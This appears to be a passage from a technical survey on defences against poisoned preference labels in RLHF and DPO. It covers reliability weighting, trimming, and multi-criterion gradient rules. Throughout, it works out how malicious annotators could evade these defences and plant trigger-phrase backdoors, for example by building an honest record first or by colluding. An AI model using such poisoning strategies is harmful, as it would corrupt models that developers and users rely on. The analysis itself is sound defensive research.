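Worst-case training is easy to exploit because it treats every group's labels as correct. Another family of methods assumes that some labels are false, models how false labels arise, and estimates which labels to distrust. An annotator who lies most of the time then loses nearly all influence. But an annotator who usually labels honestly can stay trusted while giving false labels in the few cases that matter.

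### A correction for each comparison

R3M, which Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, proposed, gives each comparison its own correction $\delta_i$. Let $\Delta_i$ be the reward of the labelled winner minus that of the loser. The method assumes that the chance of the observed label is $\sigma(\Delta_i + \delta_i)$, so a large positive $\delta_i$ can explain a label that contradicts the rewards. Free corrections could explain any dataset, so R3M adds a penalty for using them:

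$$\min_{r,\,\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-\log\sigma(\Delta_i+\delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|\Big].$$

Penalising the absolute value makes many corrections exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them. For fixed rewards, the best correction is

$$\delta_i = \max\big\{\log(1/\lambda - 1) - \Delta_i,\; 0\big\}.$$

Training alternates between applying this formula, which adds almost no computation, and taking a gradient step on the reward model. The same method works for DPO, with $z$ in place of $\Delta_i$.

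R3M's corrections cap each pair's weight in the gradient at $\lambda$. Without them, a pair's weight is $1-\sigma(\Delta_i)$. A non-zero correction raises $\Delta_i+\delta_i$ to exactly $\log(1/\lambda-1)$, where the weight is $\lambda$. In the earlier example of a well-learned pair with $z=3$, one flipped label offset about twenty true ones. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it offsets about ten, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ about two. But the cap gives no protection on a topic the model has learned nothing about, because true and false labels there start with the same weight.

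Bukharin and colleagues' guarantee covers a simplified setting with a finite number $D$ of prompt-response combinations, each with its own reward. Suppose $s$ of the $n$ labels need a correction, none larger than $C$, and no reward gap exceeds $b$. With high probability, the average squared error in the estimated gaps is at most

$$\frac{4}{\gamma^2}\Big(\frac{4s}{n} + \frac{C_0 D}{n}\Big), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{b+C}+e^{-b-C}},$$

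where $C_0$ is a constant. If $s$ is no larger than $D$, the error shrinks at the same rate as with clean data. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the labels, the first term never shrinks.

The bound is very weak against annotators who lie most of the time. If reward gaps are at most 1, the squared error can't exceed 4. An annotator who picks the worse response 95% of the time on a pair with a gap of 1 needs a correction of 4. The first term of the bound then exceeds the maximum possible squared error unless fewer than one label in 90,000 is false. The theorem also uses a penalty that corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ in the objective above. This sets the cap to 1, which no weight exceeds, so every correction is zero and R3M is the same as ordinary training. The theorem therefore can't show that the corrections help.

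Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M in simulated robot control with annotators who erred on close comparisons, judged mainly by the end of a sequence, or got the clearest comparisons wrong. R3M did better than standard training in every setting except one, where the researchers flipped the labels on the clearest 6.25% of all training pairs, although some of the error bars overlapped. They also used R3M to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which then won 63.5% of dialogue comparisons against the model before preference training, compared with 57.2% when trained with DPO. On summaries, the win rates were 62.3% for R3M and 60.0% for DPO. R3M applied corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. It also did better than DPO after the researchers flipped labels at random.

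### Reliability scores for annotators

R3M doesn't use the annotator's identity. RE-PO, which Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, introduced, gives annotator $k$ a reliability $\eta_k$, the probability that one of their labels is correct. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the current model gives to the labelled preference, which is $\sigma(z)$ under DPO. The method repeats three steps:

1. It estimates the probability that each label is correct:
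$$w_i = \frac{p_i\,\eta_k}{p_i\,\eta_k + (1-p_i)(1-\eta_k)}.$$
2. It trains the model on the loss $-w_i\log p_i - (1-w_i)\log(1-p_i)$, which treats the label as true with weight $w_i$ and as reversed with weight $1-w_i$.
3. It sets $\eta_k$ to the average $w_i$ over that annotator's labels.

In practice, RE-PO works on small batches and moves $\eta_k$ only part of the way each time.

A label's weight in the gradient changes from $1-p_i$ under DPO to $w_i - p_i$. The table shows the effect on a label to which the model assigns only a 5% chance of being right.

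| Annotator's reliability | Estimated chance that the label is correct | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as DPO) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

When reliability is below one half, the weight is negative and training pushes the model against the label. This makes labels from an annotator who usually lies informative. But a sincere annotator who disagrees with the model on most pairs also gets a negative weight. This is worse for them than being ignored, because their labels move the model away from what they want.

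Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences and are not all one half. A model that is learning from poisoned labels may not meet this condition. When the researchers added random errors to the labels of one of two simulated annotators, the estimates stayed close to the true values.

The main tests used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with reference answers. Each cell gives the win rate adjusted for answer length, followed by the raw win rate.

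| Training data | Model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B | 28.5 / 28.6 | 35.5 / 33.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B | 40.8 / 42.9 | 44.1 / 46.2 |
| MultiPref | Mistral 7B | 28.8 / 26.4 | 31.8 / 28.8 |
| MultiPref | Llama 3 8B | 36.7 / 39.3 | 41.1 / 44.4 |

MultiPref has labels from 227 identified people, so RE-PO could estimate a reliability for each of them. The UltraFeedback data don't identify annotators, and Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one. The largest gain, 7 points, therefore can't have come from telling annotators apart. That gain also depends on the starting reliability. Starting at 0.9 gave the 35.5% in the table, but 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 gave only about 31%.

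*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) proposed a related method, RGPO, for datasets in which several people label each pair. RGPO estimates reliability before training, using only the agreement between annotators. Each annotator has a three-by-three table of probabilities showing how often they choose A, B or a tie when the true answer is A, B or a tie. RGPO alternates between inferring the true answers and updating the tables, then drops the pairs inferred to be ties. Finally, it gives more weight in the DPO loss to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. This adjustment is mild, because no pair's weight falls below one half.

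On MultiPref, RGPO raised Llama 3's length-adjusted win rate from 35.6% with DPO to 38.3%. It discarded 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% for a simple vote. On the harder Arena-Hard test, Llama 3 improved from 43.7% to 46.6%, but Qwen2.5 fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Huang and colleagues found that most of the lowest-scoring annotators had labelled very few pairs, so a low score may reflect too little data rather than poor work.

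### Guarantees for a corrupted share of samples

R3M, RE-PO and RGPO each assume a particular pattern of errors. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes an attacker who can inspect the whole dataset and change up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the samples in any way, including their responses and labels. "Offline" means training uses a fixed dataset.

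Their method estimates the reward parameters $\theta$ with a trimmed likelihood:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \;\max_{|S| = (1-\varepsilon)N}\; \sum_{i\in S} \log P_\theta(\text{label}_i).$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples and $S$ is the subset that the method keeps. The method fits the parameters, drops the $\varepsilon N$ labels that are least likely under the fit, and repeats both steps until the likelihood stops improving. This is enough if only the labels are corrupted. An attacker who also changes the responses can distort their features, so the method first filters out pairs with extreme features. It then uses a policy-learning algorithm that also tolerates corruption. When the data don't cover every feature well, the method chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across all rewards that are plausible given the labels.

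How much reward the final policy loses depends on *coverage*, or how well the clean data represent the features that matter. Under uniform coverage, the clean pairs vary in every direction of the feature space. The two weaker conditions compare the data with what a good policy needs. The table shows only how the bounds depend on $\varepsilon$ and omits the factors for the number of features and the length of the task.

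| Coverage condition | Growth with $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon = 1\%$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | $\varepsilon\exp\!\big(\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}\big)$ | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Low relative condition number | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Mandal and colleagues describe the first rate as $\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}$, which is almost proportional to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is very small. When $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the rate is hardly better than $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

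The coverage conditions matter because an attacker will look for gaps. Suppose only 80 of a dataset's 10,000 pairs contain a certain phrase. An attacker with $\varepsilon = 1\%$ can change 100 pairs, enough to replace every honest label on that phrase, and no method can recover the true labels from the remaining data. Assuming uniform coverage with a useful constant excludes this case, but it also excludes many of the rare triggers that make backdoors effective.

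*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to $n$ agents that act in a shared environment, each with its own reward. Each sample contains one preference per agent, and the attacker can change a fraction $\varepsilon < 1/2$ of the samples. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. The *Nash gap* is the sum of what each agent could still gain by such a change. Ignoring errors that shrink with more data and computation, the gap grows like $n\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}$ under uniform coverage, and like $n\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the data cover only an equilibrium and the strategies that one agent could switch to. Finding these equilibria can be computationally infeasible, so a third algorithm targets a weaker kind of equilibrium, which keeps the square-root rate and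 makes the algorithm much faster.

### When one annotator supplies many samples

These guarantees are stated in terms of samples, but a developer worried about malicious annotators needs to count people. If we treat all of a malicious annotator's labels as corrupted, $\varepsilon$ is the share of the data that malicious annotators supplied. If 100 annotators label equal amounts, one attacker makes $\varepsilon$ 1% and four make it 4%, which doubles a bound that grows with $\sqrt\varepsilon$. One attacker who labels 20% of the data raises $\varepsilon$ as much as twenty who label 1% each. The theorem doesn't limit how much one person can label, so the developer has to set that limit.

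The theory assumes that an attacker can corrupt any pairs in the dataset. Annotators can falsify only the pairs they label, so the theory may overstate the harm they can do. Preparing for malicious annotators also means discarding honest labels when nobody attacks. In a dataset like the 70-annotator one described earlier, a developer who plans for four colluders must trim almost 6% of the labels, starting with those that fit the overall pattern worst. Many of these are likely to come from honest annotators in the minority.

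The multi-agent guarantee has limited use for annotators because Nika and colleagues state it for corrupted samples rather than corrupted agents. If we treat each agent as an annotator and one of them lies on every pair, every sample contains a false entry. Then $\varepsilon$ is 100% and the theorem doesn't apply, even though the other $n-1$ annotators are honest. The estimates for the honest annotators could still be good, because the algorithm estimates each agent's reward separately.

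### An attacker with a good record

The following calculations are original and test the methods against an attacker who labels honestly most of the time. Suppose the model gives the better response a 95% chance on every pair, and that this matches how people choose. An honest annotator will pick the other response on 5% of pairs. An attacker with 1,000 pairs can do the same but use all 50 of those labels to promote one response. RE-PO's best estimate of the attacker's reliability is 1, because the attacker disagrees with the model as often as an honest annotator would. Each false label has a weight of 0.95, the same as under DPO.

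Falsifying 100 labels instead would reduce the estimated reliability to 0.94 and the weight of each false label to 0.42. The total push would fall from 47.5 to 42, so the attacker would gain nothing by lying more. Under DPO, by contrast, the same attacker could falsify all 1,000 labels and get a total push of 950. However, Wu and colleagues found that a promotion attack can succeed with very few false labels.

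Rare topics are even safer for the attacker. If the model predicts no preference between two responses, $p_i$ is 0.5 and the formula gives $w_i = \eta_k$, so neither a true nor a false label changes the annotator's estimated reliability. An attacker can therefore build a good record on ordinary prompts and lie on every prompt that contains a trigger phrase. As the model learns those false labels, its predictions move towards them, and the labels start to raise the attacker's estimated reliability.

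RGPO can favor a minority of annotators over the majority if the minority has a better record. Suppose two colluders, who have each earned a reliability of 0.95, disagree with three honest annotators, who each have 0.7. If we leave out ties and start from even odds, RGPO gives the colluders' answer odds of $(0.95/0.05)^2 = 361$ to $(0.7/0.3)^3 \approx 12.7$, or a 97% chance of being correct. A simple vote would choose the honest annotators' answer.

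Neither R3M nor trimming keeps records of annotators, so an attacker can't gain trust by labeling honestly. But they also can't use a pattern across one person's labels, and the 50 false labels in this example look like the honest exceptions the model allows for in everyone's labels.

### A group that looks like the majority

Reliability estimates also have a basic ambiguity. RE-PO gives each observed label the probability

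$$p_i\,\eta_k + (1-p_i)(1-\eta_k),$$

which doesn't change if we replace $p_i$ with $1-p_i$ and every $\eta_k$ with $1-\eta_k$. The labels fit a world of honest annotators exactly as well as one where everyone's reliability is reversed and so are the true preferences. RE-PO favours the first explanation by starting every reliability at one half or above and by starting from a model that already behaves well. Cao and colleagues warn that it could trust the wrong labels if the initial model is badly misaligned.

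In practice, this means siding with whichever answer the initial model and most annotators support. If colluders supply most of the labels, honest annotators can end up with reliabilities below one half, and training then pushes against their labels. Colluders can also do damage with a minority of the labels. Suppose five randomly chosen people label each pair, and colluders make up 10% of a large pool. On about 0.9% of pairs, at least three of the five annotators will be colluders. If everyone has the same reliability, RGPO will accept the colluders' answer on those pairs. Colluders can't choose which pairs these are under random assignment, but they might be able to if annotators pick their own tasks.

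Trimming can fail in the same way on a narrow topic. If a topic has 60 coordinated false labels and 30 honest ones, the false labels may determine the fit and make the honest ones look like outliers. Mandal and colleagues' proof allows for coordinated labels, so the failure must come from poor coverage or from underestimating $\varepsilon$.

Experiments on these methods mostly test noise. Huang and colleagues used natural disagreement between annotators, while Cao and colleagues added random errors to existing datasets. Bukharin and colleagues came closest to testing an attack when they flipped the clearest comparisons in the robot tasks, but those flips didn't serve a particular goal, and the errors they added in their language-model tests were random. Of the work here, only the theory for offline RLHF covers a deliberate attacker with full knowledge of the data.

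### Systematic shifts and inconsistent annotators

Honest labels can also mislead a model if many people err in the same direction. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, using ten automated judges that each scored answers on one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. They trained small models to predict a simulated person's overall score from the ten judges' scores. On 2,000 examples, the best of these models explained 58% of the variation in the simulated scores, compared with 50% for a simple average of the judges' scores.

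They then replaced some of the simulated people with distorted versions. When 30% of them added random noise of up to 3 points on a 10-point scale, the aggregators still explained over half of the variation. Systematic distortions did more harm, whether people scored everything up to 2 points too high or too low or squeezed their scores into the range from 2 to 8. With half the people distorted, the aggregators explained less than 40% of the variation.

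The learned aggregators coped much better with distorted judges than with distorted training scores. When the judges were distorted, the simple average lost up to 40% of its accuracy, while the learned models stayed fairly stable because they fit a separate adjustment for each judge. But those distortions preserved each judge's ranking of the answers, so the result doesn't cover a corrupt judge that promotes a bad answer. Pairwise labels would remove part of the problem with training scores, since someone who scores every answer 2 points too high still prefers the same answers, but they would not remove a bias towards one kind of answer, such as longer ones.

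In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a bias of this kind among real annotators. They studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When the same annotator rated two prompts that made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the time the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

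To compare how inconsistent annotators were, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of each person's ratings within a harm theme, such as privacy, by the variance in random groups of the same person's ratings. If the ratio is near 1, knowing the theme does little to help predict the person's rating of a prompt. Annotators whose inconsistency was below the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful than the others. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was $-0.65$.

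Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and made average ratings stricter. Methods that weight annotators by reliability could unintentionally cause a similar shift if permissive annotators are also harder to predict. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether such filtering makes a reward model better or worse.

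The ratio is also an imperfect measure of carelessness. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild privacy questions from serious ones will have more variance within that theme than someone who rates them all 90. An attacker could easily pass the filter by applying the same false standard every time. Asking people to rate the same item twice would separate careful distinctions from careless answers, but it would also miss an attacker who lies consistently.

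## Which guarantees hold when the training setting changes

Most of the guarantees described so far come from federated learning or linear models. When developers train a language model on preferences, annotators submit labels instead of gradients, an objective often represents a criterion rather than a person, and the developer estimates gradients from small batches and passes them through an optimiser. Bounds that follow from the algebra of a single update still hold under most of these changes, but bounds on the trained model rarely do.

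### From reported gradients to submitted labels

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that in one convex setting an attacker can achieve as much with false data as with false gradients. Protection against Byzantine contributors may therefore be no stricter than preference training needs, even though the developer computes each annotator's gradient from their labels.

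Their setting is personalised federated learning. Each user $n$ has a personal model $\theta_n$, and a shared model $\rho$ connects them. Training minimises

$$\sum_n L_n(\theta_n) + \sum_n R(\rho,\theta_n),$$

where the penalty $R$ grows as a personal model moves away from the shared one. It can be the squared distance $\lambda\|\rho-\theta_n\|^2$, the plain distance $\lambda\|\rho-\theta_n\|$, or the smooth version $\lambda\sqrt{1+\|\rho-\theta_n\|^2}$.

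The theorem assumes convex losses, a constant step size and one of these penalties. It also assumes that personal models are learnable, meaning that a user who supplies enough honest data gets a personal model arbitrarily close to the one they want, whatever data the others submit. Under these assumptions, an attacker can move the shared model to a given target by reporting convergent false gradients if and only if they can bring it arbitrarily close to that target by submitting a false dataset.

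The proof turns the gradients into a personal model and then into data. Suppose the false gradients settle at $g$ and hold the shared model at the target $\rho^\dagger$. Under the squared penalty, a personal model $\theta$ contributes the gradient $2\lambda(\rho-\theta)$ to the shared model, so the attacker can get the same effect from the personal model

$$\theta^\spadesuit = \rho^\dagger - \frac{g}{2\lambda}.$$

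The attacker then labels data according to $\theta^\spadesuit$. With enough such data, learnability ensures that training recovers a personal model close to $\theta^\spadesuit$. Conversely, any personal model learned from false data produces a gradient that the attacker could have reported directly.

For example, suppose nine honest users have so much data that their personal models stay at 1. Under the squared penalty, the shared model is the average of the personal models. An attacker who wants the shared model to be $-1$ needs a personal model of $-19$, since $(9-19)/10 = -1$.

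The smooth penalty prevents this. A user whose personal model is at distance $u$ from the shared one pulls on it with force $\lambda u/\sqrt{1+u^2}$, which is always less than $\lambda$. The nine honest users together match the attacker's maximum force at a distance of 0.11, so the attacker can't push the shared model below about 0.89. The theorem still holds under this penalty, but neither false data nor false gradients can move the shared model far. The server can also reject any reported gradient longer than $\lambda$, because no personal model could have produced it.

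Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the penalties on MNIST with ten honest users, each holding 6,000 images. The attacker wanted the shared model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. At each step, the attacker inferred the honest users' previous combined gradient from the last change in the shared model, then reported the gradient that would bring the model closest to the target. The attack took over the shared model under the squared penalty but failed under a smooth $\ell_2$ penalty.

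The researchers also converted the attack on the squared penalty into false data. Adding 2,000 fabricated images to the 60,000 honest ones was enough to shift every label as intended. But many of the fabricated images had pixel values outside the normal range, and keeping them within it required far more images. Because convergence was slow, the researchers started training close to the expected poisoned model. The result confirms that the poisoned model minimises the loss, but not that ordinary training would reach it quickly.

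### What the equivalence means for preference labels

The theorem applies directly to linear reward models fitted to preference pairs by logistic regression, one of the methods that Farhadkhani and colleagues prove to be learnable. If each annotator has a personal linear reward model, the limits on what any rule can achieve against Byzantine contributors also apply to annotators who submit false labels.

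One such limit concerns disagreement. With $F$ attackers among $N$ contributors, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model stays within

$$C \times (\text{largest distance between two honest contributors' preferred models})$$

of the honest average if $C$ is less than $F/(N-F)$. This is true even if every honest contributor supplies unlimited labels. With 10 attackers among 100 contributors, the smallest possible $C$ is 0.11.

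The equivalence no longer holds when attackers can supply only a limited number of labels, because the theorem assumes they can supply as many as they need. For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a single false data point can be enough, but its size grows with the number of users, which would make it easy to detect. With points of ordinary size, the number of points their construction needs grows with the square of the number of users.

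We can also calculate a limit on how hard an attacker can pull on the shared model through preference labels. This calculation is our own and omits the small penalty that the theory puts on the size of each personal model. When training finishes, the attacker's pull must equal the gradient of the attacker's own loss. If feature vectors have length at most 1, each label adds at most 2 to that gradient, so $n$ labels give a pull of at most $2n$. With fifty labels the pull is at most 100, while a Byzantine contributor's pull has no limit under the squared penalty.

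The theory also assumes that each user's losses are summed. If a developer averages them instead, each annotator's influence is limited to 2, however many labels they supply. This restrains attackers, but it also removes the guarantee that honest annotators who supply more labels will get a personal model closer to what they want.

The theorem also assumes that attackers choose which examples to label. An annotator who is assigned pairs may never see one that affects the target. The equivalence is therefore most relevant to users who write their own prompts and can submit a lot of data.

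### From one objective per contributor to one per criterion

Methods for aligning language models usually apply these rules to criteria instead of people, as RACO does. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines MGDA with reinforcement learning. It computes a gradient for each criterion's reward model, divides each gradient by its length raised to the power $p$, and finds the shortest weighted average of the results.

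The power $p$ in GAPO determines how the criteria share the improvement. Plain MGDA improves every criterion with positive weight by the same amount, to first order. Under GAPO, the improvement is proportional to $\|g_i\|^p$, so a criterion with a larger gradient improves more. Multiplying a reward by a constant has no effect on the update direction when $p = 1$, but it does when $p = 2$. In that case, if two gradients are at right angles, the update points the same way as their plain average, so inflating a reward becomes useful to an attacker again.

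Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for helpfulness and harmlessness. The scores below come from reward models on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, and higher is better.

| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 |
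| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 |

GAPO with $p=1$ scored higher than plain MGDA on both criteria. But the same reward models were used to train and score the policies, so false labels in the reward models' training data could have raised both the training reward and the test score. A separate evaluation by GPT-4o also favoured $p=1$ over $p=2$.

*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) uses DPO with a separate preference dataset for each criterion. The method divides each criterion's gradient by its loss, computes MGDA weights from the scaled gradients, and applies those weights to the original gradients. The aim is to favour criteria that are still far from their optimum, as a large loss with a small gradient suggests.

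This method doesn't always find a shared descent direction, which is MGDA's central property, although Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe it as doing so. The following counterexample is original. Suppose two criteria have losses of 0.6 and 0.3 and gradients $(0.6, 0)$ and $(-0.18, 0.24)$. Dividing each gradient by its loss gives two vectors of length 1, so each gets a weight of one half. Applying those weights to the original gradients gives $(0.21, 0.12)$. The inner product of this update with the second gradient is $-0.009$, so a small step raises the second loss. At the start of DPO training, all the losses equal $\ln 2$ and the method is the same as MGDA, so the problem can appear only once the losses differ.

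The experiments used UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, each rated for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the best-rated responses in the dataset. For the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model, MGDA-Decoupled raised the difference between the overall win and loss rates by 2.3 percentage points and was the only method with a statistically significant overall improvement. Its advantage over equal weights on individual criteria was less than one point. For the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, MGDA with normalised gradients did slightly better than MGDA-Decoupled on three of the four criteria.

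### An attacker inside one criterion

An original example shows why these rules don't restrain individual annotators. Suppose a model has three parameters. The first affects helpfulness, the second harmlessness, and the third affects only responses to prompts that contain a rare trigger phrase. Honest helpfulness labels give the gradient $(1,0,0)$, and harmlessness labels give $(0,1,0)$. An attacker labels some of the helpfulness pairs, and those labels give the gradient $(0,0,1)$.

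| Attacker's share of helpfulness labels | Helpfulness gradient | MGDA update |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(1,\,0,\,0)$ | $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$ |
| 10% | $(0.9,\,0,\,0.1)$ | $(0.49,\,0.45,\,0.05)$ |
| 50% | $(0.5,\,0,\,0.5)$ | $(0.33,\,0.33,\,0.33)$ |

The developer averages the attacker's gradient with the honest ones before running MGDA. Every update in the table lowers the losses for both criteria, as the theorem guarantees, but the last two also train the backdoor. Normalising the helpfulness gradient or capping its weight would not remove its third coordinate.

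The developer could instead apply a robust rule within each criterion and then use MGDA across criteria. If nine of ten helpfulness annotators submit $(1,0,0)$, their coordinate-wise median is $(1,0,0)$, and the update is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ again. Taking the median over all the annotators at once would remove helpfulness from the update. With ten annotators for each criterion, only nine of the twenty gradients have a non-zero first coordinate, so the median of that coordinate would be zero.

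Some details of training can increase an attacker's influence within a criterion. In MGDA-Decoupled, the largest dataset determines the number of steps, and the algorithm repeats pairs from smaller datasets to fill those steps. A false label in a dataset half the size of the largest therefore appears about twice as often as one in the largest. In UltraFeedback, each prompt has four responses, so changing the rating of one response can affect three pairs for that criterion.

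Later work relaxes MGDA's veto between criteria. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that training can get stuck if it never lets one criterion become temporarily worse. Their method, PLC, gives every generated token an advantage for each criterion. If a criterion's advantage is negative but the others' combined advantage $S$ is positive, PLC multiplies the negative one by

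$$\frac{2}{1+e^{S/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ sets how gradually the objection fades. In a test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, PLC scored 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness according to a language-model judge, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for GAPO.

This prevents a single poisoned criterion from blocking the others, but it can also suppress a legitimate penalty. Suppose false labels raise a response's helpfulness advantage to 3, while an uncorrupted harmlessness model gives it an advantage of $-2$. With equal weights, the ordinary combined advantage is $0.5$. With $\tau = 1$, PLC multiplies the harmlessness advantage by 0.095, which raises the combined advantage to 1.4. Inflating one criterion therefore adds reward directly and also shrinks the penalty from a criterion with the opposite sign.

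The main experiments on GAPO, MGDA-Decoupled and PLC measure trade-offs between criteria and include no malicious annotators, so they provide no evidence that these methods are robust to preference poisoning.

### From exact gradients to small batches

MGDA's descent guarantee assumes exact gradients. To see how well it holds in practice, Hu and colleagues measured the share of participating users whose training loss did not rise in each round of FedMGDA+ on CIFAR-10.

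The share stayed below 100% with batches of 10. When all 400 of a user's training images were in one batch, it approached 100% as the step size decreased during training. FedMGDA+ had a higher share than the other methods in both settings. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference between the settings to noise in the small batches. But users passed through all their data once per round, so a batch size of 10 also meant 40 local steps instead of one. The experiment can't separate the effect of noise from the effect of taking several steps before combining the results.

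The convergence theorem covers only one full-batch step per user in each round. It also requires the step sizes $\eta_t$ to satisfy

$$\sum_t \eta_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \sigma_t\eta_t < \infty,$$

where $\sigma_t$ measures the noise from sampling users. If the noise stays constant, these conditions contradict each other, so the theorem applies only if the noise shrinks over time.

Noise is especially troublesome for a rule that lets any one contributor veto an update. Suppose 100 honest contributors share a one-parameter model and all have a true gradient of 1. If small-batch noise gives each an independent 5% chance of a gradient with the wrong sign, at least one gradient will have the wrong sign in 99.4% of steps. MGDA then returns zero, while the plain average would usually still point the right way. A language model has many more parameters, so its gradients are much less likely to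 cancel exactly, but noise can still make an update raise an honest contributor's loss.

Normalisation's bound is less sensitive to these changes. A contributor's normalised gradient has length at most 1, however noisy the gradient is and however many local steps produced it, so the $2/m$ limit on one contributor's influence still applies. Noise does make honest contributors' gradients less accurate.

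### Optimisers, adapters and partial gradients

The optimiser can also undo a guarantee about the aggregated gradient. Vári-Kakas and colleagues apply Adam to the combined gradient. Suppose 99 contributors submit $(1,0)$ and an attacker submits $(0,1)$, where the second parameter again affects only prompts with a trigger. The normalised average is $(0.99, 0.01)$, but Adam's first step moves both parameters by almost the same amount. The attacker therefore gets a full-sized step on the second parameter after submitting only 1% of the gradients. In a real language model, honest and malicious gradients share most parameters, which should reduce the effect, but the $2/m$ bound on the gradient still doesn't limit how much the model changes.

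Low-rank adapters, which Tan and colleagues used to train PLC, keep a large weight matrix $W$ fixed and train two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it. Multiplying $B$ by 10 and dividing $A$ by 10 leaves $BA$, and therefore the model's behaviour, unchanged, but it makes the gradient for $A$ ten times as long and the gradient for $B$ a tenth as long. Normalisation and MGDA can therefore give different updates for models that behave identically. A loss that is convex in $W$ is also generally not convex in $A$ and $B$, so theorems that need convexity generally no longer apply.

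GAPO saves memory by calculating gradients only for the model's last layer and using them in place of the full gradients. This can miss conflicts in earlier layers. Suppose two criteria have gradients $(1,5)$ and $(1,-1)$, where the first number belongs to the last layer and the second to an earlier one. The last-layer gradients are identical, so equal weights appear to improve both criteria. But equal weights on the full gradients give $(1,2)$, which has an inner product of $-1$ with the second gradient and so raises that criterion's loss. MGDA on the full gradients would return $(1,0)$ and improve both criteria.

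### From linear models to neural networks

The result that each flipped label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount depends on fixed features. So do most bounds on how many false labels a linear reward model or log-linear policy can withstand. Training a neural network, however, changes its features.

Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with the equivalence theorem. If two neurons in the same layer swap places along with their connections, the network behaves exactly as before but its parameters differ. The model a person wants therefore corresponds to more than one set of parameters, and the distance between two people's parameters may be a poor measure of how differently their models behave. Rules that combine gradients computed at the same current model are less affected, because everyone's gradients use the same arrangement of neurons.

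The theory still applies when a network's earlier layers are fixed and only the last layer is trained, as a linear model. Farhadkhani and colleagues attacked the last layer of a CIFAR-10 image classifier in this setting, with ten honest users. They turned their attack into false data by submitting made-up feature vectors instead of images. A real attacker would have to find images that produce those features. Similarly, someone attacking a reward model with fixed earlier layers would have to write responses with the right features, which an annotator who only labels assigned pairs can't do.

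### From the reward model to the policy

A small error in a reward model can become a large change in the policy. Under the best RLHF policy, a response's probability scales with $\exp(r/\beta)$, so if poisoning raises one response's reward by $\delta$ and leaves all the others alone, the odds of that response increase by a factor of

$$e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward change of $\delta = 0.5$ multiplies a response's odds by about 148, so a probability of 0.1% rises to about 13%. With $\beta = 1$, the same change multiplies the odds by only 1.6. Real training may not reach the best policy, but the formula shows why a bound on the reward model's average error isn't enough. The average can stay small while the error on one response is large, and policy training favours responses whose rewards are too high. A limit on the change in any single response's reward would carry over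 to policy training much better.

### From a fixed dataset to continual feedback

The bounds for corrupted samples assume a fixed dataset in which the attacker controls a share $\varepsilon$. A developer who keeps collecting feedback has to define $\varepsilon$ over the data used in each training run. If an attacker supplies 100 of 10,000 pairs, $\varepsilon$ is 1%. But if all 100 arrive in a weekly batch of 500 and the developer trains only on that batch, $\varepsilon$ is 20%.

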